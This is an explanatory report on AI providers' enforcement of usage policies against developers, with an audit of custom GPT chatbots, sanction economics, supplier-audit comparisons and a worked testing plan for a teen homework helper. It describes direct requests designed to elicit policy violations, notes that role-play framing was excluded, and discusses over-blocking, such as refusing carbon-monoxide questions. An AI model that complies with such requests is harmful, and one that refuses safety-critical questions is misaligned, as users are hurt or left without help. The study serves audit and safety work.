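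The researchers searched the store for words connected with three prohibitions in OpenAI's policies at the time. They used "girlfriend" and "romantic" to find companion chatbots, "hacker" and "coding" for threats to privacy, and "homework" and "exam" for academic cheating. The searches returned 821 chatbots. The researchers dropped 19 that had no description and 20 because of technical failures, leaving 782.

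GPT-4o then wrote five requests tailored to each chatbot's description, all asking directly for something the policy might forbid. A script typed them into the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o also marked the replies, using a more detailed version of OpenAI's policy that the researchers had written. A chatbot failed if any of its five replies broke the rules.

In all, 459 of the 782 chatbots (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Popular chatbots were about as likely to fail as obscure ones.

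#### How reliable the figure is

The researchers checked GPT-4o's marking against a person's on 40 replies and reported 97.5% accuracy, or one mistake. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

Errors also add up over five replies. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable replies, a chatbot that followed every rule would still have about a 12% chance of failing. Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity chatbots failed, so the rate of wrong flags must have been lower for this group. False alarms could still account for many of those failures, but they can't explain a failure rate of 98%.

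People also found some replies hard to judge. Three of the researchers independently marked 30 replies and agreed well when the request was direct. Their agreement was little better than chance when the request was framed as a story or role-play, so they left such requests out of the main test. A developer can hardly be confident of following the policy if three people who have studied it can't agree on what breaks it.

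The choice of chatbots limits the result more than the marking does. A search for "girlfriend" finds chatbots that are likely to break a rule against romantic companions, so the share of all custom GPTs that break the rules could be much lower than 58.7%. Rodriguez and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because long conversations or cleverer requests might expose more violations. That is reasonable for the chatbots they tested, but not for the whole store.

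A failure also means only that a chatbot broke the rules when somebody asked it to. A homework assistant that wrote one complete essay on request would fail, even if its real users only asked for help with grammar. OpenAI, not the researchers, decides whether writing the essay counts as academic dishonesty.

#### Failures that come from the provider's model

The researchers repeated 688 of the sets of requests on ordinary ChatGPT. In this group, 382 custom chatbots had failed, and GPT-4 without customization also failed the same requests in 348 of those cases. Customization seems to have caused or worsened the problem in the other 34. In another 14 cases, the custom chatbot passed and GPT-4 failed.

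In about nine in ten of the failures, the developer's chatbot behaved much as OpenAI's own product did. A developer can add an instruction not to write whole essays, and the policy arguably requires something of the kind. But it would be odd for OpenAI to penalize a developer because a study aid writes essays that ChatGPT will write for anyone. Changing the base model would do more good, because it would correct hundreds of chatbots at once.

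The romantic chatbots are a better target for sanctions, because some of their developers clearly intended the violation. Several gave their chatbots a romantic persona or added links to outside companion services. ChatGPT didn't adopt such a persona or provide such links in response to similar requests.

#### What OpenAI did with the results

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI the evidence. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and told them to report each chatbot through a public form, which was impractical for hundreds of chatbots. Over the next two weeks, seven disappeared from the store, including ones for simulating a romantic partner, cheating on coursework and malicious hacking. If the researchers had reported all 459, the removal rate would be 1.5%.

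OpenAI had plenty of time to find the romantic chatbots itself. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) had already described finding several by searching for "girlfriend", and the same search still worked for Rodriguez's team. OpenAI could have found these violations with a simple keyword search, so it more likely gave them low priority than lacked the means to detect them.

Cost is a poor excuse for not testing chatbots. The researchers spent $10.06 to automatically write requests and mark replies for all 782 chatbots, or a little over a cent each. They estimated that paying a person in the UK to spend five minutes on each would cost about $1.25 per chatbot. OpenAI could run the automated test on 100,000 chatbots for about $1,300 and have people check only the failures.

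### Violations nobody has counted

No comparable audit covers products built on the API, partly because there is no public list of them to sample from. Researchers have to start from what companies advertise. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys marketed as running on leading AI models. Whether a toy breaks the provider's rules depends on which model it actually uses, which can be hard to establish, as the FoloToy case shows.

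Product tests also tend to measure harm by the tester's standard instead of the provider's. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three toys, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. The provider's policy may have allowed some of those outputs, so the 27% can't be used to calculate how many violations a provider missed, though a parent may reasonably care more about the 27%.

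The number of sanctions doesn't show how well a provider enforces its rules unless the number of violations is also known. A provider that banned 100 developers last year might have caught half of the 200 who broke its rules or a tenth of 1,000. If it bans 200 this year, violations may have doubled, or its detection may have improved.

A provider could estimate what share of violators it catches by checking developers at random. Suppose it has 100,000 active developers and closely examines 1,000 of them, whether or not its classifiers have flagged them. If 30 are breaking the rules, the true share is probably between 2% and 4%, or very roughly 3,000 developers. If the provider had banned 100 developers, it would have caught only about 3% of violators. If the sample contained no violators, the small number of bans would be much less concerning.

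The reviewers would have to use each product as a customer would, as PIRG's testers did with Kumma, because they can't tell from logs that a voice is coming from a teddy bear. They would also need to know the subject well enough to recognize bad advice.

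## Do account-level sanctions lead developers to invest in safety?

A developer has reason to spend on safety to protect its account if the account is valuable and violations often lead to sanctions. For many developers, at least one of those conditions doesn't hold. No known study measures how developers' safety spending responds to sanctions, so the evidence comes from economic reasoning, formal models and other industries.

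### What the threat is worth to a developer

An account-level sanction is a penalty on a developer's whole account, such as suspension or closure. A precaution protects the developer by making a violation less likely, and its value for this purpose is

value = fall in the chance of a violation × chance that a violation leads to a sanction × loss from the sanction

The boiler company's first round of testing costs $30,000 and cuts the chance of a serious failure by 15 percentage points. Assume for now that every such failure breaks the provider's policy and that the provider sanctions 30% of violations. If losing the account would cost the company $100,000, the testing is worth 0.15 × 0.30 × $100,000 = $4,500 as protection against a sanction. If the loss were $1 million, the testing would be worth $45,000, and the company should buy it. The break-even loss is about $667,000.

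| Chance that a violation leads to a sanction | Value of testing if the loss is $100,000 | Value of testing if the loss is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $450 | $4,500 |
| 30% | $4,500 | $45,000 |
| 60% | $9,000 | $90,000 |

This is a simple version of deterrence theory, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968. The theory assumes that offenders weigh what they gain from an offense against the penalty and the chance of incurring it. A provider can raise that chance by looking harder for violations, but it has less control over the penalty, because it usually does no more than close the account. If the account is worth only $100,000, the testing isn't worth buying even if the provider catches every violation.

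The value of an account also has little to do with how much harm the product could cause. A serious failure of the boiler assistant would cost other people $500,000. If the chance of a sanction is 30%, the company's incentive to prevent a failure would match that harm only if losing the account cost it about $1.7 million. If the account is worth $3 million, a second round of testing would cost the company $30,000 and save it $36,000 in expected losses from sanctions, but would prevent only $20,000 of harm to others. Sanctions can therefore lead a large company to test too much and a small one with the same product to test too little.

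Even a weak threat of account sanctions can persuade a company to test if it also fears lawsuits. If the company expects courts to make it pay for 35% of serious failures, testing saves it $26,250 in damages, slightly less than the testing costs. Protecting a $100,000 account adds $4,500, and the total of $30,750 is enough to justify the cost.

The assumption that every failure breaks the policy probably overstates the incentive to test. Some providers' policies may not cover bad advice about a gas leak, and their classifiers would probably miss it. The chance of a sanction is then close to zero, so the test does almost nothing to protect the account, however much the account is worth. A developer that cares only about keeping its account will pay for a filter that catches questions about chemical weapons and skip the gas leak test.

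### Developers with little to lose

The loss from a ban depends mainly on how quickly the developer can replace the model. If the assistant earns the boiler company $2,000 a day, and moving to another provider takes five days and $10,000 of engineers' time, a ban costs $20,000 and testing is worth $900 as protection against it. If the move takes 90 days and $100,000 of engineers' time, the ban costs $280,000 and testing is worth $12,600. FoloToy, the maker of the talking teddy bear, resumed sales ten days after OpenAI suspended it.

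Experience with a particular model makes switching harder. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a market in which a developer adapts one provider's model and can later move to a rival's. While using the original model, the developer learns its strengths and typical mistakes, which makes further work on it cheaper. The less of that knowledge carries over to the rival's model, the easier it is for the original provider to keep the developer as a customer.

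A developer who would find it expensive to leave a provider would also find it expensive to be banned, though Xu and colleagues don't study sanctions. Easy switching probably lowers prices, and supporters of open-weight models promote it for good reasons, but it also makes a provider's threats deter developers less.

How much a banned developer loses also depends on the form of customization. The developer loses a model fine-tuned at OpenAI, because it stays on OpenAI's servers, but would keep a downloaded open-weight model. The developer can also take instructions, manuals and test questions from its own files to another provider, though they may need changes. OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning therefore probably leaves its future customers with less to lose from a ban.

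Providers could share lists of banned developers to make it harder for them to switch providers. That would strengthen threats that providers intend to carry out, but one provider's mistake could then shut an innocent developer out of the whole market.

Small firms can't lose more than they have. If a start-up has $50,000 and its product does $500,000 of damage, its victims can collect at most $50,000. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Even if courts made it pay every time, testing that cut the risk of such damage by 15 percentage points would save it only $7,500, so it wouldn't spend $30,000 on the testing.

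A provider's ban can influence some start-ups with little cash more than a lawsuit can, because they may expect large profits from their apps and the provider can threaten those profits before anyone is hurt. The threat is much weaker if the founders can return under another company's name.

### When end users break the rules

A developer can also lose its account over something a customer typed, which gives it a strong reason to watch its users.

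Safety identifiers show the provider which end user sent a request. They make a developer's monitoring more productive, because a developer who receives a warning can investigate one customer instead of all of them. But they also let the provider block that customer without sanctioning the developer's account, which gives the developer less reason to monitor anyone.

Suppose the boiler company's account is worth $1 million, and a filter for abusive messages costs $10,000 a year. Without identifiers, the filter cuts the yearly chance of losing the account over a user's conduct from 4% to 1%, so it is worth $30,000. With identifiers, the filter might cut that chance only from 0.5% to 0.1%, so it would be worth $4,000. The company would then cancel the filter and leave the provider to deal with abusive messages.

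That could be good if the provider's blocks stop more abuse than the filter did. But the company knows things the provider doesn't, such as whether a customer has a boiler or has made 40 bookings under different names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the principle, from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, any party with nothing at stake is likely to do too little.

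Developers still have something at stake because OpenAI warns that a whole organization can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI could make this clearer by publishing the rate of blocked users that would trigger a review, such as more than one in every 10,000. Developers would then have a reason to keep abuse down without fearing that a single customer could destroy their business.

Customer identifiers do not help with the developer's own mistakes. If the assistant tells a customer who smells gas to relight the burner, blocking that customer would not correct the advice.

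### Wrongful bans and over-caution

Careful developers get less protection from their precautions if providers also ban people by mistake. The value of a precaution then depends on the difference between the chance of a sanction after a violation and the chance of one without a violation:

value = fall in the chance of a violation × (chance of a deserved sanction − chance of a mistaken one) × loss from the sanction

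With a $1 million account and a 30% chance of a deserved sanction, a 5% chance of a mistaken sanction reduces the value of the boiler company's testing from $45,000 to $37,500. A 15% chance reduces it to $22,500, and the company no longer has enough reason to buy the testing.

Fear of a mistaken ban can also make developers avoid subjects that might trigger a classifier. The boiler company might block every message that mentions poisonous gas. A customer who asked about the symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning, which a faulty boiler can cause, would then get no answer and could die. Yet the block would make financial sense for the company. Answering such questions would probably bring in no bookings, and if it added half a percentage point to the yearly chance of losing a $1 million account, it would have an expected cost of $5,000 a year.

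Some banks have responded to money-laundering rules by closing the accounts of whole groups of customers, including ones who had done nothing wrong, a practice known as de-risking. A bank earns little from a small money-transfer firm but could face a huge fine if that firm moved criminal money, and checking each firm is expensive. A developer could respond similarly by refusing all users from one country, or all questions about chemistry.

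### Large customers

A provider may be slower to punish a more profitable customer. Closing an account that brings in $5 million of profit a year costs it far more than closing one that brings in $2,000. The large customer might get a phone call and a few weeks to fix the problem, while the small one is suspended automatically.

Leniency wouldn't necessarily remove a large developer's incentive to invest in safety. A 3% chance of losing a $10 million account makes the boiler company's testing worth $45,000, the same as a 30% chance of losing a $1 million account. A provider also risks more bad publicity when a popular product fails. There seem to be no public figures on whether providers treat large customers more leniently.

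### Models of bargaining between providers and developers

The calculations so far treat the provider's own safety work as fixed. In practice, a provider may do more or less of it depending on what its customers do, and economists have modeled this.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a company that makes a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular market. The two agree on how to share the revenue. The maker then decides how much to improve the model, and the adapter decides how much further to improve it. Each improvement costs more than the last, and a company with a larger share of the revenue has more reason to pay for it.

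In the 2023 model, a provider with all the bargaining power may still leave some revenue to the developer. If costs rise with the square of the improvement, and the developer's improvements cost half as much as the provider's, the provider does best by taking two-thirds of the revenue. The developer can also resell the AI model without improving it, or walk away. A provider that demands expensive precautions without cutting its price could therefore lose the customer. The 2023 model covers only performance and includes no safety rules or penalties.

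#### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety. In the simplest version, the provider brings the model to safety level x, and the developer raises it to y. Revenue equals y, so customers pay more for a safer product. If the two companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

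provider's profit = 0.5y − x²

developer's profit = 0.5y − (y − x)²

Without a rule, the provider and the developer each add 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If the regulator requires only the developer to reach 0.49, the provider stops investing in safety because it knows the developer must meet the minimum anyway. The developer then makes the whole investment and stops at 0.49, slightly below the level reached without a rule.

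| Rule | Provider adds | Developer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Developer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and developer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the developer alone will backfire in this way however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share. A rule can't backfire this way if the minimum it sets is at least as high as the level the companies would reach without it.

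Minimum safety requirements for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Each would do more if it could rely on the other, and a rule makes their promises credible. Without one, the developer would go back to adding 0.25 once the provider had paid for its part.

These results apply to providers' terms only by analogy, because in the model a regulator sets the minimum and always enforces it. A provider that wrote the rule would want a much higher minimum than 0.49, since the developer would pay for most of the extra safety. Under the same formulas, a minimum of 1.00 that applied only to the developer would give the provider a profit of about 0.41 and leave the developer with none. In a real market, the developer could switch to a provider with easier terms.

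The assumption that customers pay for safety is also doubtful for the boiler app, because its customers can't see how much testing the company has done. But, as the model implies, a provider that makes developers responsible for testing has less reason to make the underlying AI model safe, even when that would be cheaper for everyone.

#### A model with competing developers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing developers. Only the developers bear the cost of accidents, through fines and damage to their reputations. The provider invests in safety and then negotiates its fees, after which each developer decides how much safety work to add. Tsoy suggests that the two models give different results because Laufer and colleagues use a simpler cost formula and leave out competition and the details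 of bargaining over fees.

In Tsoy's model, each developer aims for a certain total amount of safety work, including the useful part of the provider's work. If the provider does more, the developer does correspondingly less, so the total stays the same until the developer stops investing. After that, further work by the provider makes the product safer.

Higher fines raise developers' safety targets, but with diminishing returns. If doubling the safety work halves the avoidable cost of accidents, that cost has to quadruple before developers double their target. Competition pushes developers to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, but it also leaves them with less profit to protect, so each developer's target falls as more competitors enter. The provider may spend too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees.

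Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. In the model, companies also pay a fine for each accident, so they always have a reason to prevent the next one. But a developer that already expects to lose its account has nothing more to lose from another violation, so a provider that wants the developer to behave better has to leave it a way to keep the account.

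### What happened when Gap began dropping suppliers

The closest comparison with measured results comes from clothing factories. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025) studies the retailer Gap, which inspects its suppliers for violations such as unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Like an AI provider, Gap sets standards for independent companies and can stop doing business with them.

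Gap's inspectors visited each factory about once a year, and a computer turned their findings into a score. Factories that scored below a cutoff failed. The researchers compared factories that narrowly failed with factories that narrowly passed. These were probably very similar apart from the grade, so failing was the likely cause of later differences between them. The study covers 1,366 factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019.

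Before mid-2016, a factory that failed an audit got extra help fixing its violations but faced little risk of losing Gap's business. Failing had almost no effect on its later results. Gap then kept the help but also threatened to stop buying from factories that failed. After that, failing an audit made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass the next one. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found support for this in audits by a separate program run by two international organizations.

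To make the threat believable, Gap began sending the senior purchasing managers who decided where to place orders to meetings with factories that had failed audits. Before that, a supplier could reasonably have concluded that the labor rules were a formality and that Gap really cared about price and delivery. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*, Gap dropped more than 40% of the factories that failed two audits in a row in 2017 and 2018. By contrast, researchers found 459 custom chatbots breaking OpenAI's rules, but only seven of them disappeared from its store in the weeks after the researchers submitted their evidence.

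The suppliers that improved most either had long relationships with Gap or faced strong competition. Long relationships can make switching buyers expensive, because a supplier may have organized its work around its current buyer's systems. The result fits the argument that developers who can easily change providers have less to fear from a ban.

The study is good evidence that a threat can work when help alone doesn't, but it can't show what a threat would do without help. Gap gave each factory a list of its violations, steps for fixing them and usually at least one more chance. OpenAI, by contrast, has sometimes refused to tell a developer which requests led to a warning. A developer who doesn't know what went wrong may respond by blocking harmless subjects or looking for another provider, neither of which makes the product safer.

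Gap's inspectors could also walk through a factory and interview the workers, while an AI provider sees mostly text. The 22-point effect applies to factories near the cutoff. Managers of a factory with much worse conditions might have tried harder or decided that passing was impossible.

Warnings have also changed behavior on social media, though not for long. In an experiment on Twitter, researchers warned some users who had posted hateful language that they could lose their accounts. *Short of Suspension* (2021) reports that such a warning can reduce hateful language, at least in the short term. The effect was gone after a month, according to Salon's *Researchers have found a simple way to reduce online hate speech* (2021). The warnings came from the researchers' own accounts, so messages from Twitter might have worked better. The users were also individuals with no business at stake. Even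 so, the result gives providers a reason to check on a developer again some weeks after a warning.

### Rewards for careful developers

Buyers that punish suppliers for poor standards don't always reward improvement. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* examines another clothing retailer, known for its attention to labor conditions. The retailer dropped factories with poor standards but did not order more from factories that improved. If anything, factories whose standards got worse tended to receive more orders.

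A reward has some advantages over a threat. Developers claim it by showing what they have done, so the provider doesn't have to catch anyone. It can also influence a start-up that has almost nothing to lose. The drawback is that the provider also pays developers who would have been careful anyway.

Protection against copyright claims is one conditional reward that AI providers already offer. Microsoft promises to defend customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, as it stood in April 2026, lists what Azure OpenAI customers must do to qualify. They must include a system instruction to avoid copyright infringement. They must also test their product for output that reproduces other people's work, deal with any significant continuing problem and keep a report of the results.

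Products that generate open-ended text must also use filters that block known protected text and attempts to trick the model. For products that write code, the filter for protected code may flag a match instead of blocking it, but the customer must then comply with the cited license. The boiler assistant probably needs only the instruction and the report, since it has a narrow purpose. When Microsoft adds a condition for an existing service, customers generally have six months to meet it.

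To the boiler company, this protection is worth the chance of a claim times the cost of fighting it. If the company expects a 1% chance each year of a claim that would cost $500,000, the protection is worth $5,000 a year. A $3,000 copyright test would then be worth buying even if Microsoft never looked for violations.

OpenAI offers similar protection, but with broader exceptions. A customer loses the protection if it or its end users don't use a relevant safety feature. The customer must also have the right to use the files it trained the model on. This gives the boiler company a reason to find out who owns its repair manuals before fine-tuning on them.

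Another exception applies if the customer modifies the output or uses it "in combination with products or services not provided by or on behalf of OpenAI". Read literally, that could exclude an assistant that combines the model's answers with the customer's own booking software. A developer has less reason to take precautions if it can't tell whether they will earn the protection. Microsoft's list is clearer, because a customer can check its product against each item.

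Neither company's copyright protection gives developers a reason to test advice about gas leaks. A provider could extend this protection to injury claims, for a fee, if the developer had carried out specified safety tests. After the first round of testing, the boiler assistant's expected harm to others is $25,000, so the cover would have to cost at least that much if the developer were liable for every failure. The testing condition would be essential because a developer with unconditional cover would pay nothing after an explosion, and its testing would save money only for the provider.

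Microsoft's customers have to hand over the test report only if someone makes a claim. A developer that never ran the tests, or lost the results, might not find out until then that it has no protection.

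## What would a careful developer do and keep on record?

Suppose a company with six employees wants to sell schools a homework helper for students aged 13 to 17. In December 2026 it starts customizing a hosted model with a system instruction, 40 sample conversations and a searchable collection of lesson notes. It doesn't plan to fine-tune the model, partly because OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers.

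The homework company can get general guidance from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile, both of which are voluntary. NIST says organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions in its companion playbook as suit them, so the company has to decide which steps are worth the effort.

### Choosing a provider

The company reads the terms before it writes any code. It can't use Gemini, because Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid services that under-18s are likely to access. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow the product, but their conditions differ.

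Anthropic says it will periodically audit organizations that serve minors. It may suspend customers that have a high violation rate or refuse to add safeguards when asked. It may also supply a child-safety system instruction for customers to combine with their own measures. Its guidelines call the safeguards "recommendations" in places, but its usage policy says products for minors "must comply" with them, so a careful developer would treat them as mandatory from the start.

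As of June 2025, OpenAI's services agreement barred customers from letting minors use its services without a parent or guardian's consent, so students can't sign up on their own. The homework company still chooses OpenAI because schools can send the consent forms home with their other paperwork.

The company wanted the helper to detect when a student was frustrated and switch to a gentler tone, but OpenAI's usage policies also ban inferring people's emotions in educational settings, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic has a similar ban, so switching to Anthropic wouldn't get around the problem. The helper should still be allowed to look for signs of self-harm, since that is a safety reason.

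### Listing harms and setting pass levels

Two employees and a retired teacher then list what could go wrong. They can start from OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which provides policies on six risks: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI wrote the policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight model for classifying text, so the homework company can use them as a list of harms and later as a filter.

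OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, and they leave out several risks of this product. Students will ask the helper to write whole essays, which OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty probably covers. The helper will sometimes teach wrong chemistry. Some students may tell it about self-harm late at night, when no adult they trust is awake. Others may come to depend on it too much. Everyone.ai, one of the organizations OpenAI consulted, has its own policy addressing that risk.

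The company writes 600 test prompts and, before running any of them, decides how many failures it will accept. NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds like this as part of a "go/no-go" decision. If the company waited for the results, people who had spent three months building the product could talk themselves into accepting almost any number of failures.

The company allows at most ten failures: two on dieting, two on dangerous or age-restricted activities, and six on essays. It allows none on sexual or violent content or on emergencies. It also requires evidence that customization hasn't raised the failure rate by 2 percentage points or more. Wrong answers to schoolwork are likely to be much more common, so the company tests for them separately, using 300 problems with an answer key.

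The markers also need to know what counts as a failure. In an emergency, a reply that only declines to discuss the subject could leave a student alone with the problem. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says that OpenAI's own models should encourage teenagers to seek trusted support offline and, if the danger is imminent, urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The developer uses this as its definition of a pass.

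### Comparing the original and customized models

The company sends the same 600 prompts to the original model and the customized one. It tells the original model only that its users are 13 to 17, so the comparison measures the effect of the company's own changes. It shuffles the replies before marking so the markers can't tell which model wrote them.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Failures allowed | Original model's failures | Customized model's failures |
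|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual or violent content and roleplay | 150 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-harm and other emergencies | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dieting and body image | 100 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Dangerous challenges, alcohol, vapes | 100 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Requests to write a whole assignment | 150 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 600 | 10 | 6 | 18 |

The original model fails 1% of the time and the customized model 3%, a rise of 2 percentage points. Some of that could be luck. The usual way to allow for luck is to calculate a standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary from one set of prompts to another:

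standard error = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 600 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 600) ≈ 0.0081, or 0.81 percentage points

95% interval = 2 ± 1.96 × 0.81 ≈ 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points

The whole interval is above zero, so customization probably made the model worse on prompts like these. The true rise could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 points.

This formula treats the two sets of replies as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. A more exact calculation accounts for how many prompts both models failed. If the customized model failed all six prompts that the original failed, plus 12 others, the interval narrows to about 0.9 to 3.1.

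With only 300 prompts and the same failure rates, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 4.2 points. A developer might then report no significant difference and launch. The homework company's rule prevents this mistake by requiring the top of the interval to be below 2 points. A small test has a wide interval, so it makes the product harder to approve under this rule.

### What to do after a failed test

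The customized model fails the comparison and exceeds both the overall limit and the limits for three types of prompt, so the company shouldn't launch it yet.

If students have 20,000 chats a month and one in 500 touches on a risky subject, a 3% failure rate means about 1.2 bad answers a month, compared with 0.4 from the original model. Somebody will probably argue that this is few enough to launch anyway, but one of those answers could be a starvation diet for a 14-year-old with an eating disorder.

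The company reads all 18 failures. In seven of the eight dieting cases, the student had presented the question as nutrition homework, and the model had followed a line in the system instruction that told it never to leave a student without an answer. The company rewrites that line and adds two sample conversations in which the helper explains nutrition but declines to plan a diet.

The developer then runs the 600 prompts again to check that the change worked and broke nothing else. Because it wrote the fix with those prompts in mind, it also needs 600 new ones. On the new set, the original model fails 6 and the customized model fails 7, all within the limits for each type. The confidence interval for the difference in failure rates is about −1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, so the product passes.

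The company should record every attempt, including failed ones. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 3% chance of failing ten or fewer of 600 prompts. A developer who tried five new sets of 600 prompts without fixing anything would have about a 14% chance of getting at least one such result.

If the fix hadn't worked, the company could have limited the helper to mathematics or given up on the product. NIST's *Manage* advises organizations to decide whether to deploy a system at all, since AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. A searchable collection of worked examples might serve many students nearly as well.

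### Limits, reviewers and incidents

Students choose their subject and school year from a menu, and each message can have at most 1,500 characters. They can't message each other or upload photos. The photo rule will annoy students who want to photograph a worksheet, but it saves the company a lot of work. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests that developers whose products handle images consider tools that compare each upload with known child abuse material.

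The company uses OpenAI's six teen policies to filter replies. It also used them to write many of its tests, so the filter and the tests may miss the same things. For this reason, an employee reads 50 randomly chosen chats a month, whether or not the filter flagged them.

The operations manager reviews alerts on weekdays, and one of the founders covers weekends and holidays. If the filter flags 1% of 20,000 monthly chats, they will have 200 alerts to review, which takes less than seven hours at two minutes each. Both also receive OpenAI's warning emails. Neither reviews alerts overnight, so the helper's reply to a student in danger has to include crisis contacts without waiting for a reviewer.

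OpenAI recommends writing a response playbook that sets out who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases, what to do about users who break the rules, and who makes those decisions. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says that US platforms that know of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The homework company registers with the center before launch so that it won't have to work out the procedure during an emergency.

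NIST also suggests planning how to shut a system down. All six employees can switch the helper off, but only the founders can switch it back on. The company practices this once before launch. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from a US privacy group, includes NIST's advice to practice incident response plans and measure how well they work.

Suppose in March a mother complains that the helper gave her son a two-day fasting schedule before a wrestling match. The filter missed it because the boy had asked how to "make weight". An employee switches off nutrition questions within an hour and finds the chat. The company apologizes to the mother and suggests she speak to the boy's doctor if he followed the schedule. It then adds 20 prompts about weight classes to its test set, fixes the filter and repeats the full test before turning nutrition questions back on. The new prompts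 follow another NIST suggestion in EPIC's guide, which is to test under conditions similar to past incidents. The company also records how long it took to respond and to finish the repair, two measures NIST suggests tracking.

### What to keep, and who might ask for it

| Record | What the homework company keeps | Who might ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Origin and license of the lesson notes and sample conversations | A publisher that alleges copying |
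| Versions | Exact model name, system instruction, filters and settings for each release | An expert witness after an injury |
| Test sets and results | Every prompt, both models' replies, the marks, failed attempts | A school considering a purchase, an insurer, a court |
| Decisions | Pass levels and their date, who approved the launch and why | A regulator, a court |
| Complaints and incidents | Date, reporter, description, effects, people affected | OpenAI during an appeal, a regulator |
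| Fixes | What changed, when, and the result of the retest | The parent who complained, a court |
| Permissions | Parents' consent, dated copies of the provider's terms | A parent, OpenAI |

The table broadly follows NIST's suggestions, which include keeping a history of tests and noting which version of the underlying model each system uses. The company should save the replies as well as the totals. Once OpenAI retires the model, nobody can ask it the same questions again, and a court couldn't learn from a total of 18 what the helper said about dieting.

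The reasons for a decision can be brief. For the failed test, the company might write, "On January 20, we decided not to launch because the test found 18 failures against a limit of 10, mostly involving diet plans. We are rewriting the instruction and will then test on new prompts." Both founders sign the note.

Records can also harm the company, just as sign-up answers can harm a provider that ignores them. If the company had found 18 failures and launched the next day, an injured student's lawyer could use the records against it. But failing to test, and so having no records, would not be a defense.

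Students' chats need more caution, because a leak could expose what a teenager wrote about self-harm. The company deletes ordinary chats after 60 days. It keeps chats linked to a complaint for longer, with names removed where possible, and stops deleting relevant material if a lawsuit looks likely.

### Testing again when a model is retired

A test result applies only to the model the company tested, and providers regularly withdraw models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, and GPT-4.1 users got only three months. A homework helper that has to run for a whole school term shouldn't depend on a preview model.

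If the homework company had launched on GPT-5 mini in the autumn of 2025, it would have had to replace both its model and Evals, OpenAI's service for storing and running tests, at almost the same time.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's schedule |
|---|---|
| June 3 | Announces the end of Evals |
| June 11 | Announces the end of GPT-5 mini |
| October 31 | Makes existing tests in Evals read-only |
| November 30 | Closes Evals |
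| December 11 | Shuts down GPT-5 mini |

OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini also changed during the notice period. In August, *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Terra, but OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Terra. A company that had spent July testing the first model would have had to choose between keeping it and repeating the tests on the newer one.

A newer model may well be safer in general, but it can respond differently to an instruction written for the older one. The line about never leaving a student without an answer might do more harm in a model that follows instructions more closely. The company should run its 600 prompts on the old customized model, the new original model and the new customized model while all three are available. If the new customized model does worse than the new original model, the company's instruction or examples are probably the cause. If both do worse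 than the old customized model, the new model itself is the more likely cause.

OpenAI advises developers who are migrating to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare outputs, latency and cost. Its guide to Evals describes such tests as essential for reliable applications, "especially when upgrading or trying new models". The same page announces that the Evals service is closing.

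Moving the tests takes some work too. In a June guide, OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, and explains how to recreate each test in it by hand. The new results are separate from the old ones, and developers have to check any automatic grader again before relying on it. In another forum thread, *Deprecation notice*, one developer reported looking for an export button and not finding one.

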